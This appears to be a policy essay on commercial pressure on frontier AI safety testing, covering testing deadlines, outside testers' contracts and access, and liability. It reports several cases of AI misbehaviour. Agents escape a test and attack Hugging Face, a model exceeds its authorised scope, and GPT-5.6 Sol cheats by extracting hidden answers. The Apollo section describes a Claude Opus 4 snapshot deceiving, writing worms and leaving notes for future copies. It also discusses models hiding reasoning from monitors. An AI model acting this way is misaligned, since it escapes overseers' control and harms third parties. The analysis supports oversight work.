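In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the cut as from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless", and some researchers said that the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

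These accounts all come from one newspaper report. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who described less time and fewer resources for testing. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. But a framework sets thresholds and safeguards, and a company could meet them on paper while giving its testers very little time.

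Shorter testing isn't always worse. OpenAI built many reusable tests for GPT-4, and software can run some of them much faster than people can. Expert red-teaming and uplift studies don't speed up this way, so a tester with only a few days has to leave them out. A company can also run many kinds of test but spend little time on each. In July 2026, 15 months after the Financial Times story, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and work with outside testers.

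OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta and xAI when it shortened its tests. Delay costs a company more when it has close competitors, because customers who want the best available model can buy someone else's. Sales staff can also estimate how much revenue a week's delay would lose, but nobody can say with confidence what another week of testing would find.

#### Releasing the model before the results

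Pressure to release can also delay or prevent the publication of test results. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new public models. According to Transformer, some people argued that the promise did not require a report on the day of release. On that reading Google kept its promise, but OpenAI's omission is harder to defend unless GPT-4.1 was not a significant new model.

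A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. Google may have finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro and taken longer to write up the results. But in the weeks before the report came out, people were already using the model, and nobody outside Google could tell whether the tests were finished. Late publication also weakens the incentive to test well, because a poor test may embarrass the company only after it has won customers.

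### The standing of safety staff

A test can change a release only if the people who run it have some influence. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. People who don't know what tests a company promised can't object when it drops one. OpenAI's safety leadership was also changing at the time, and the head of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evaluations and the safeguards a model needs, had been in the job for only two months.

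Executives usually have formal authority over model releases. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. Meta's safety framework gives its board no power over release decisions. One argument for letting executives make the final decision is that they have to weigh safety against the company's other obligations, and may sometimes have good reason to think their safety staff too cautious. But the same executives are responsible for revenue and launch dates, and safety staff who expect to be overruled have little reason to ask for more time to test.

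Staff who lose an argument inside the company can raise their concerns outside it, but doing so is risky for them. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies when the institute collected its evidence. Its reviewers also found that practice did not always match policy. They criticised Meta in particular for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from speaking negatively about the company.

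### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

Safety frameworks are supposed to settle these arguments before a company has a finished model to sell and a launch date to meet. Companies write the frameworks themselves, and a framework works only if the company still follows it when doing so becomes expensive.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments too.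 For example, OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

A company can give a serious reason for such a condition. If it stops alone, a less careful competitor may build the same dangerous model a few months later, and the careful company will have lost revenue and influence without making anyone safer. This argument is sound for a single company whose competitors will continue regardless. But when every leading company adopts the same condition, each is free to continue because the others are continuing, and none of the pledges restrains anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of pausing if several companies in several countries stop together on terms they can all verify. That would solve the problem in principle, but neither has offered to pause first.

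Removing a pause pledge makes test results matter less, because a bad result has smaller consequences for the company. It does not directly reduce testing, and Anthropic still tests its models extensively and publishes the results. A company can also weaken a framework without rewriting it if the thresholds are vague, and the reviewers found that few thresholds were numerical.

### California's suit against OpenAI

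On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its testing practices, after the company's AI agents escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and broke its own internal policies, while telling the public that it kept the models under strict control. It also claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

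California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported those cases itself and that the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

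OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more money for monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

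No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's reply has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems broke into places where they should not have been. But it does not answer the claim that OpenAI broke its own rules. If competition pushes every company towards the same shortcuts, we should expect similar failures at other companies whether or not the shortcuts were reasonable. A trial could produce better evidence than any index, because the state could demand internal messages about why managers made their decisions.

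### Liability

The suit also illustrates one pressure towards more testing. A company that expects to pay for harm its model causes has a financial reason to look for problems first. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the July attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

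The fixed penalties may be too small to matter. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum. California has also asked for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and for an order to change its practices, either of which could cost far more. Florida's maximum is $10,000 per violation, and PPC Land (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the state's claims.

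Negligence and strict liability give companies different incentives to test. In a negligence case, a company can use a record of thorough testing to help show that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company is liable even if it was careful, so testing helps only by preventing harm. In both kinds of case, a test result can become evidence against the company. Florida's allegation about suppressed warnings, for example, would be much harder to make if nobody at OpenAI had written any warnings. A badly advised company might conclude that it is safer not to test. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith, which would reduce the incentive to avoid testing.

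### Customers and reputation

Business customers can refuse to buy a model that embarrasses them. One person told Reuel and colleagues that companies worry about damage to their reputation, so they pay most attention to toxic output, which corporate risk management already covers. Sensitive content was also the most consistently reported of the seven subjects in the study. An interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

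Customers make a company test for the harms they would suffer themselves. A bank that buys a customer service model wants to know whether it insults people or invents account balances. The bank has much less reason to ask whether someone else could use the model to design a pathogen. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, who are rarely the developers' customers.

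Concern for its reputation can encourage a company to test or to keep quiet. After the July attack, and in the week of California's suit, OpenAI announced that it would give four outside organisations deep access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It linked the agreements to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House. Yet interviewees told Reuel and colleagues that developers avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad, and play down bias because of the political climate. Such a company may still run the test and keep the result private, or decide that a test it can't publicise isn't worth its staff's time.

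Staff who believe in the work also push companies to test more thoroughly. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times took a professional risk by objecting to short deadlines, and current and former OpenAI employees have warned publicly about losing control of AI. It's hard to measure how often they change a decision, since the arguments that succeed are usually not made public. Staff can also leave, which gives a company that depends on scarce researchers some reason to keep them satisfied.

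### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September it shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story based on Wall Street Journal reporting. ITPro gives the same reason.

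The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives, because liability, reputation, sales and concern for safety all favoured holding back. The company was still dealing with the July attack, in which its agents had gone far beyond their task, and state officials were investigating. Releasing another model with the same kind of fault would have put its reputation and legal position at risk. The fault would also have annoyed customers, since few businesses want an agent that does things they did not authorise.

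A harder case would be a model that works well for its customers but endangers other people. OpenAI faced something closer to this with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, and released the model with restrictions. Companies seem most willing to act on a test result when the fault makes the product worse. Otherwise, they seem to look for a safeguard that lets them sell it.

### A worked example: one more week of tests

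A company can make a sensible commercial decision that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a developer has finished its planned tests and is considering another week of testing. The extra tests have a 2% chance of preventing a harm that would cost $5bn, but delaying the launch by a week would cost the company $70m.

Suppose a week of testing has a 2% chance of preventing $5bn of harm, and delaying the launch by that week costs the company $70m. The expected benefit to society is $100m, which is more than the delay costs, so the company should run the tests. But if the company would bear only 20% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and the victims would bear the rest, the week of testing is worth only $20m to the company. It would lose $50m on average by testing, so it launches without the tests.

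In general, the company gains from a week of tests only if

*chance of preventing the harm × size of the harm × share the company bears > cost of delay*

With these figures, a week of testing pays for itself for the company only if the company bears more than 70% of the harm. If its share stays at 20%, the week must have a more than 7% chance of preventing the harm. For society, the week is worthwhile if that chance is above 1.4%, so a company that follows its own interest will skip every week of testing with a chance between 1.4% and 7%.

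Testing usually finds more in the first week than in later ones. The next table adds invented figures for four consecutive weeks, each costing $70m. The week described above is the third.

| Week | Chance of preventing the harm | Value to the company | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $100m | $500m |
| 2 | 4% | $40m | $200m |
| 3 | 2% | $20m | $100m |
| 4 | 1% | $10m | $50m |

The company tests for one week, which is two weeks less than society would want. It stops too early even though it has some concern for safety and can truthfully say that it delayed its launch for tests that cost $70m.

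In practice, nobody knows the real probabilities, and the people who estimate them often work for a company that would like them to be low. If managers believed that the third week of testing had a 1% chance of preventing the harm when the true figure was 2%, they would stop after the second, even if the company had to bear the full $5bn. The example also leaves out that testing has value only if the company acts on what it finds, and that the tests themselves can cause harm, as they did at Hugging Face.

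The $70m may overstate the cost to society. If $50m of it is business that moves to a competitor, society is only $20m worse off, and even the fourth week would be worthwhile. But a delay also keeps a useful model from people, and the company's lost revenue does not include everything they lose.

The result also depends on how long competitors test. If every developer had to test for the same three weeks, fewer customers would switch, and a week's delay might cost this company $15m instead of $70m. The third week would then be worth its $20m to the company, even with no change in liability. This is the best argument for rules or agreements that bind all the leading developers.

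Liability gives companies less incentive to test for the largest harms, relative to what is at stake, because they can't pay out more than they own. A company with $50bn in assets would bear at most 5% of a $1tn catastrophe. For harms that large, thorough testing depends more on staff believing it matters, on rules that apply before release, and on outsiders with enough access to find what the company has missed.

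## Who are the contracted testers, and on what terms do they work?

A developer that wants outsiders to test an unreleased model has few organisations to choose from. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are a few dozen worldwide. These organisations need models, data and logs that only the developers have, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that this gives developers control over outside testing.

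### Individual experts and red-teaming groups

Developers recruit many individual experts for short pieces of work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts. That is an average of about 12 hours each, although some worked much longer. An expert can try ways of getting around a model's safeguards in that time, but can't build a new test.

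Some contracted testers have knowledge that a developer's own staff may lack. For one GPT-5 campaign, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to find out whether the model could help someone plan a violent attack. For each request, the testers saw one answer from GPT-5 and one from the older model o3, without knowing which was which, and rated which was safer. This is a good way to compare two models, but the safer answer could still help an attacker.

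Other campaigns used organised groups. In one, two outside red-teaming groups spent two weeks testing ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to other services, for prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. The groups were therefore testing the finished product as well as the model.

OpenAI also asks specialists for a judgement that it distinguishes from red-teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving a panel of experts a helpful-only model and asking them to try their own biological scenarios. The experts scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. But they have to guess what a novice could do with the answers, which a human uplift study would measure directly.

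### Commercial firms

Some firms run their own tests on a developer's model. OpenAI reviewed an assessment of GPT-5 by Irregular, a security company, before Irregular published it. Gray Swan used its own attack software, Shade, to measure how well GPT-5 resisted prompt injections.

Other firms help write tests that the developer runs itself. Gryphon Scientific, which had worked with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting, helped OpenAI design its long questions about biological threats and the rubrics for grading the answers. The score is still a first-party result because OpenAI ran the test.

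Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds benchmarks that measure how well models do the work of particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40m funding round in August, according to CNBC (2026). Its growth may reflect demand from businesses choosing a model more than demand for safety tests.

Scale AI also tests models, but it mainly sells training data, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), chose Scale as the first outside company to assess models on its behalf. The two planned to design tests together. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* says that developers of any size could then take the tests with Scale and choose whether to share the results with government institutes.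 The government's role gave the tests some authority, but developers could still decline to take them or withhold bad results.

Larger companies have also entered the field. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, for its first embedded evaluations in autumn 2026. Microsoft's AI Red Team tested several checkpoints of GPT-5 over several weeks. More than 70 of Microsoft's security and safety experts took part, and their software ran almost a million hostile conversations with the model.

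Microsoft's team did this work as a second-party tester. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, which gives it a reason to look for faults. But it has also invested heavily in OpenAI and benefits when the models sell, so its incentives are mixed.

### Nonprofits and research organisations

METR, SecureBio and Transluce are nonprofits. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Transluce does research on AI systems and how to evaluate them. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

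These organisations bring tests that they have developed while evaluating several models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. SecureBio has its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. A tester that uses the same test on several developers' models can compare them, which a developer's own staff can't easily do before a competitor's model is on sale.

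METR has grown quickly. CNBC reports that it announced about $71m in commitments in August 2026, raised over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6m in 2024. These figures are not directly comparable, because donors may fulfil commitments over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that in October 2024 donors committed about $38m to a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17m for METR. That $17m is more than METR's total contributions for 2024, so some of it must have fallen outside that total.

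METR gets most of its money from foundations and individuals, and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts free access to developers' models but no payment from them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline.

Testing organizations remain small, even with more money. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, while the developers whose models it tests employ thousands of people. New donations can pay for more staff, but few people are both skilled at getting the most out of a model and deeply knowledgeable about a field such as virology. Several developers may also release models in the same month, and each will want its testers at short notice.

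### How outside testing became routine

In 2024, critics complained that the leading laboratories hardly used outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, before their release, and the critics had expected such tests to become normal. They also objected to counting a few hours of red-teaming as an outside evaluation, because a specialist organisation may spend thousands of hours developing its tests.

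METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a list of its past evaluations that fits the complaint. The list shows none in the 17 months between those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and that of GPT-4o in August 2024. Between August 2024 and April 2025, METR added six evaluations that it labels partnerships with a developer, and two of DeepSeek models done without DeepSeek's involvement. By late 2026, METR had piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

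The 2024 complaint is therefore out of date for the largest American developers. It is harder to tell how much outside testing Google DeepMind arranges because, as Brundage and colleagues note, the company often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Readers can't ask an unnamed tester what access it had or whether it agrees with the company's summary of its work.

Today's critics accept that the tests happen but object to the terms. Brundage and colleagues find that testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If a tester refuses poor terms, the developer can ask someone else or release the model without that test.

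### An ordinary engagement

METR's testing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, followed a common pattern for outside tests. METR published more of the terms when it tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026.

#### Selection and notice

OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 by area of risk, covering long unsupervised tasks, scheming, deception and attempts to evade human control, planning laboratory work, and hacking. METR measured the model's time horizon, and OpenAI also used SecureBio's virology test. Testers can decline an invitation to take part, but they have no legal right to be invited.

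Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. A tester whose staff are busy with another model must drop that work, do a smaller test or decline the new job.

#### The confidentiality agreement

OpenAI's outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company has published excerpts from its contracts. Under these terms, confidential information includes unreleased models, all their outputs, the tester's own results from them, and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt lets testers publish research from their work only if it is non-commercial and OpenAI has approved it in writing.

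The definition of an unreleased model includes any saved version that the public never received. A tester that finds a fault in an early saved version may therefore need OpenAI's permission to describe it, even after the final model is on sale. The public loses little if OpenAI has fixed the fault, but if a similar one remains in the released model, the tester has to find it there before publishing freely. Under the stricter excerpt, the tester would need approval even then.

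Another excerpt is less restrictive. Most of its confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work on the publicly released version of the model without approval. Two testers of the same model can therefore have different freedom to publish.

Testers have their own confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know its abilities, testing schedule and developer, and they discuss it by codename. These precautions make developers more willing to share a model, but they also limit how many colleagues can check the work while there is still time to correct it.

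#### Scope and access

OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended, meaning that the outside team uses its own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular ability. OpenAI still chooses which abilities the team tests.

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers access to early checkpoints and selected results of its own. Where a tester needed it, OpenAI agreed not to keep the data the tester sent to the model. Organisations that tested hacking and biology had versions of the model with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's full written reasoning.

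METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly. It also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about how the company had trained the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

#### Draft, review and publication

METR shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August, according to METR staff member Lucas Sato. OpenAI released the model six days later. If the report had contained a serious warning, OpenAI would have had less than a week to investigate it and retrain the model, strengthen the safeguards or postpone the launch.

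OpenAI reviews and approves outside reports before publication to protect confidential information and check facts. Sato listed what METR removed from its public report on GPT-5: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to the interim report. He wrote that none of this affected the report's conclusions or tone. But outside readers can't judge how much weight the checklist deserves without seeing the questions and answers.

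When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post about the evaluation (METR, 2026). The two organisations had an informal understanding that this review would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

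A developer's right to block a report can influence the tester even if the developer never uses it, because the tester knows about it while writing. There is no sign that this happened here, and METR described the right openly, which counts in its favour. But an informal understanding depends on the people who made it, and a new legal team at OpenAI could read the contract literally.

OpenAI summarises outside tests in its system cards. The GPT-5 card has dozens of sections, including a short one on METR's work. METR also published its own report, as some other testers do, so readers can compare the two. When a tester publishes nothing, outsiders have only the company's summary.

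### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

A tester can examine only what the developer makes available. With "black-box" access, the tester can only send requests to a model and read its answers. With "grey-box" or "white-box" access, the tester can also see some or all of the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers further resources, such as documents. The table divides these categories more finely.

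| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public product or ordinary API | Send requests and read the answers | What a user can get from the model while its safeguards are on |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Make the same requests without most refusals | Whether the model has a dangerous ability, as far as the tester can bring it out |
| Raw reasoning | Read the model's working before it answers | Whether a low score or good behaviour looks deliberate |
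| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether practice reveals a hidden ability or undoes the safety training |
| Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | Examine or change what happens inside the model | Whether its internal activity fits what it writes |
| Internal documents and staff | Read records and question the people who built the model | Whether evidence supports the developer's claims about training and monitoring |

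The levels of access can't simply be ranked, because the most useful kind depends on what the tester wants to find out. A tester who has a model's weights may know nothing about incidents during its internal use, while the incident reports may go to someone who can't run any tests.

Suppose a model refuses to help design a pathogen. A tester using the public product learns that the safeguards stopped the tester's requests, but can't conclude that the model lacks the ability. A version without safeguards shows whether the model could have helped. If that version also fails, its reasoning may show whether it tried, and fine-tuning may show whether it only needed more training.

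OpenAI gave METR far more access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and more information about it, than the public gets. METR had API access to the final checkpoint, the raw reasoning, and a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up the software the model uses to work on code, and updated answers to METR's questions about risk.

#### Claims that the tester has to take on trust

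Raw reasoning is useful to testers only if it reflects what the model is doing. If a developer penalizes a model in training whenever its reasoning reveals a bad intention, the model may learn to hide the intention. A tester would then see no sign of it in the reasoning and could wrongly conclude that it was absent.

When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it asked OpenAI about the assumptions behind its risk assessment and published OpenAI's assertions beside them. OpenAI asserted that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities or put direct training pressure on it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR deserves credit for showing readers which parts of its argument depended on OpenAI. But a tester with only API access can't confirm such assertions, so a conclusion that relies on them is not fully independent of the developer.

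The problem persisted in 2026, when METR wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that future models might seem better behaved because they had learned to avoid detection. It thought ordinary pre-release tests, which don't include deep access to a company's internal systems, could not rule this out.

#### The case for limits on access

Developers have good reasons not to give every tester full access. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. A helpful-only model could give dangerous instructions to anyone who broke into a tester's account. Internal documents contain methods that competitors would like to copy. A small nonprofit may also have weaker security than the developer.

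These reasons apply much more strongly to some kinds of access than to others. A developer can let a tester read raw reasoning or fine-tune a model on the developer's own computers without handing over the weights. It can also show documents to a few named people on its premises. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and pilots with METR and Apollo Research, as examples of deeper access. Developers can evidently arrange such access when they want to.

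Kalkar and colleagues, citing Charnock and co-authors (2026), report that developers have limited testers' access to details of the model. Limits that appear halfway through a test are especially damaging because they can stop a tester from following up a worrying result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends that both sides agree on access rights before an assessment begins.

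### Why a short test weakens a negative result

Short deadlines most weaken results in which testers find no dangerous abilities, because a longer search might have found some. These are also the results that developers most want to publish. If a tester does find a dangerous ability, the finding is as good on the first day as in the fourth week.

According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), testers working for a short period can use basic prompts and red-teaming to find obvious weaknesses and bring out some of a model's abilities. With three weeks or less, they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build software around the model or repeat failed tests. Testers need those steps to find out whether a low score reflects the model's ability or a problem with the test.

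A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that, before the test, a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Call this chance *p*, and call the chance that the test would detect the ability, if it exists, *d*. If the test never raises a false alarm and the tester finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

*p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*)

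In a made-up example, there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and outside testers find no sign of it. If their test was thorough and would detect the ability 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. If the test was rushed and would detect it 40% of the time, the chance falls only to 13%. The system card can truthfully report in both cases that outside experts found no dangerous ability, although the thorough test is much more reassuring. Real testers rarely know how likely their test was to detect an ability, but they can at least report how long they had and what they left out.

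METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why a tester may need time to repair a test. The model often cheated on METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but regarded neither figure as robust. Given enough time, a tester could close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

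#### How much time testers get

In recent examples, testers had well under three weeks. METR had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio cut back its planned assessment of GPT-6 Astra to fit the five business days it had agreed on with OpenAI. It then received four, according to the disclosure that NPR describes.

The wider evidence, though limited, is consistent with this. Kalkar and colleagues cite Stosz and co-authors (2025) for reports of very short turnaround times, which make it hard for outside testers to reach confident conclusions. Kasten's figure of 10 to 14 days comes from his experience of the field, not from a survey. Nobody has published a full record of testing windows across companies, and testers who accepted the worst terms may be the least free to describe them.

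Longer windows have drawbacks for developers too, because staff must supervise the access for longer and a company that waits for the testers may have to delay its release. Developers could avoid some of this delay by giving testers earlier checkpoints, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The testers could then build and debug their tests on an early version and use the last few days to repeat the most important ones on the final model.

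### Two views of a good outside test

Developers and testers have each written down what they expect from an outside assessment, in documents that do not have the force of law. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, published its report in August 2025. The testers' document, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce.

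#### The developers' report

The Frontier Model Forum describes practices that its members use or are considering, and does not present them as required standards. It groups outside assessments by function: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In a confirmation assessment, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may repeat important tests, especially if a result was surprising or close to a threshold. They may instead review the method, for example to judge whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. Or they may examine the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. The report lists errors to look for in such arguments, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, which is an easy mistake to make when a rushed test finds nothing.

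OpenAI used confirmation for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Its staff fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and hacking. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead, over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can judge its response. The Forum concedes that a review of methods can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

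Robustness assessments use different methods from the developer's and include METR's tests and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Two teams that reach the same conclusion by different methods are less likely to have made the same mistake. Supplementation, such as Gryphon Scientific's work, can improve the developer's own tests but doesn't separately check the developer's conclusions.

The report asks assessors for rigorous methods, relevant expertise and good security. Before they receive sensitive material, they must show that they can protect it, and developers should give them only the information they need. This limit is sensible for security but makes testing harder, because the developer usually decides what assessors need before anyone knows what the test will find. The report sets no minimum testing period and gives assessors no right to publish.

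#### The testers' standard

AEF-1 sets out "minimum operating conditions" for evaluations, and several testing organisations have adopted it voluntarily. It includes a list of questions about the conditions of a test and the tester's conflicts of interest. It advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had four business days for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio applies AEF-1 to every model assessment it conducts, along with its own further principles.

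SecureBio's experience with Astra shows what the standard can achieve. When OpenAI offered too little time, SecureBio did a smaller assessment rather than refuse the work, and it disclosed the shortfall. The disclosure let readers give the result less weight, when they would otherwise have known only that a respected nonprofit had tested the model.

But disclosure puts little pressure on a developer if few people read it, and AEF-1 doesn't oblige developers to offer better terms. Testers could have more influence if they all refused testing periods below an agreed length. A developer in a hurry would then have to release its model without a respected tester named in its system card. The testers would risk losing the work to a firm outside the agreement, and the public would lose whatever a short test could have found. A refusal would probably work best for the models closest to a dangerous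 threshold, because that is where a developer most needs outside support for its claims.

The two documents differ because of who wrote them. The developers' report is mainly about whether testers are competent and can keep secrets, while AEF-1 is about whether testers have the conditions they need to do the work. A good contract would cover both and let the tester describe the contract's terms publicly. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published treat the terms as confidential, so a tester bound by them would need permission to answer AEF-1's questions in public.

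## Do contracted testers find what internal testers miss?

In most published cases, contracted testers reported behaviour that the developer says it already knew about. They have added more by checking a company's reasoning and comparing its model with other companies' models. But few cases have been published, and much of the evidence about them comes from the developers.

Readers can't judge what an outside test added unless they know what the developer had found before the outside testers reported. Companies rarely publish a dated record of their own findings, so the only evidence is usually the company's own statement.

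### Apollo Research and an early Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early version in case its own staff missed problems. Apollo gave the model system prompts (instructions that apply to a whole conversation) and put it in situations where deception would help it reach a goal.

The snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even inside the company.

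Anthropic wrote that these findings "largely mirrored" what its staff had observed. The staff had found that early versions obeyed harmful system prompts, for example by ordering fentanyl in a simulated online market. While investigating, they discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it, and because they doubted that the missing data was the only cause, they also changed the training in several other ways. Apollo could observe the behaviour, but finding the missing dataset required access to the training records.

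Anthropic objected that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", that none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, and that invented names such as "SocialMedia Co." looked artificial. These are good reasons not to treat the rates Apollo measured as predictions of ordinary use, but they don't explain why the snapshot's rates were so much higher than those of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic called that increase highly concerning.

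Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It inferred from similar scenarios in its own automated audit that the released version behaved about as well as other models on the market. The inference may be right, but repeating Apollo's tests would have measured directly how much the changes had helped.

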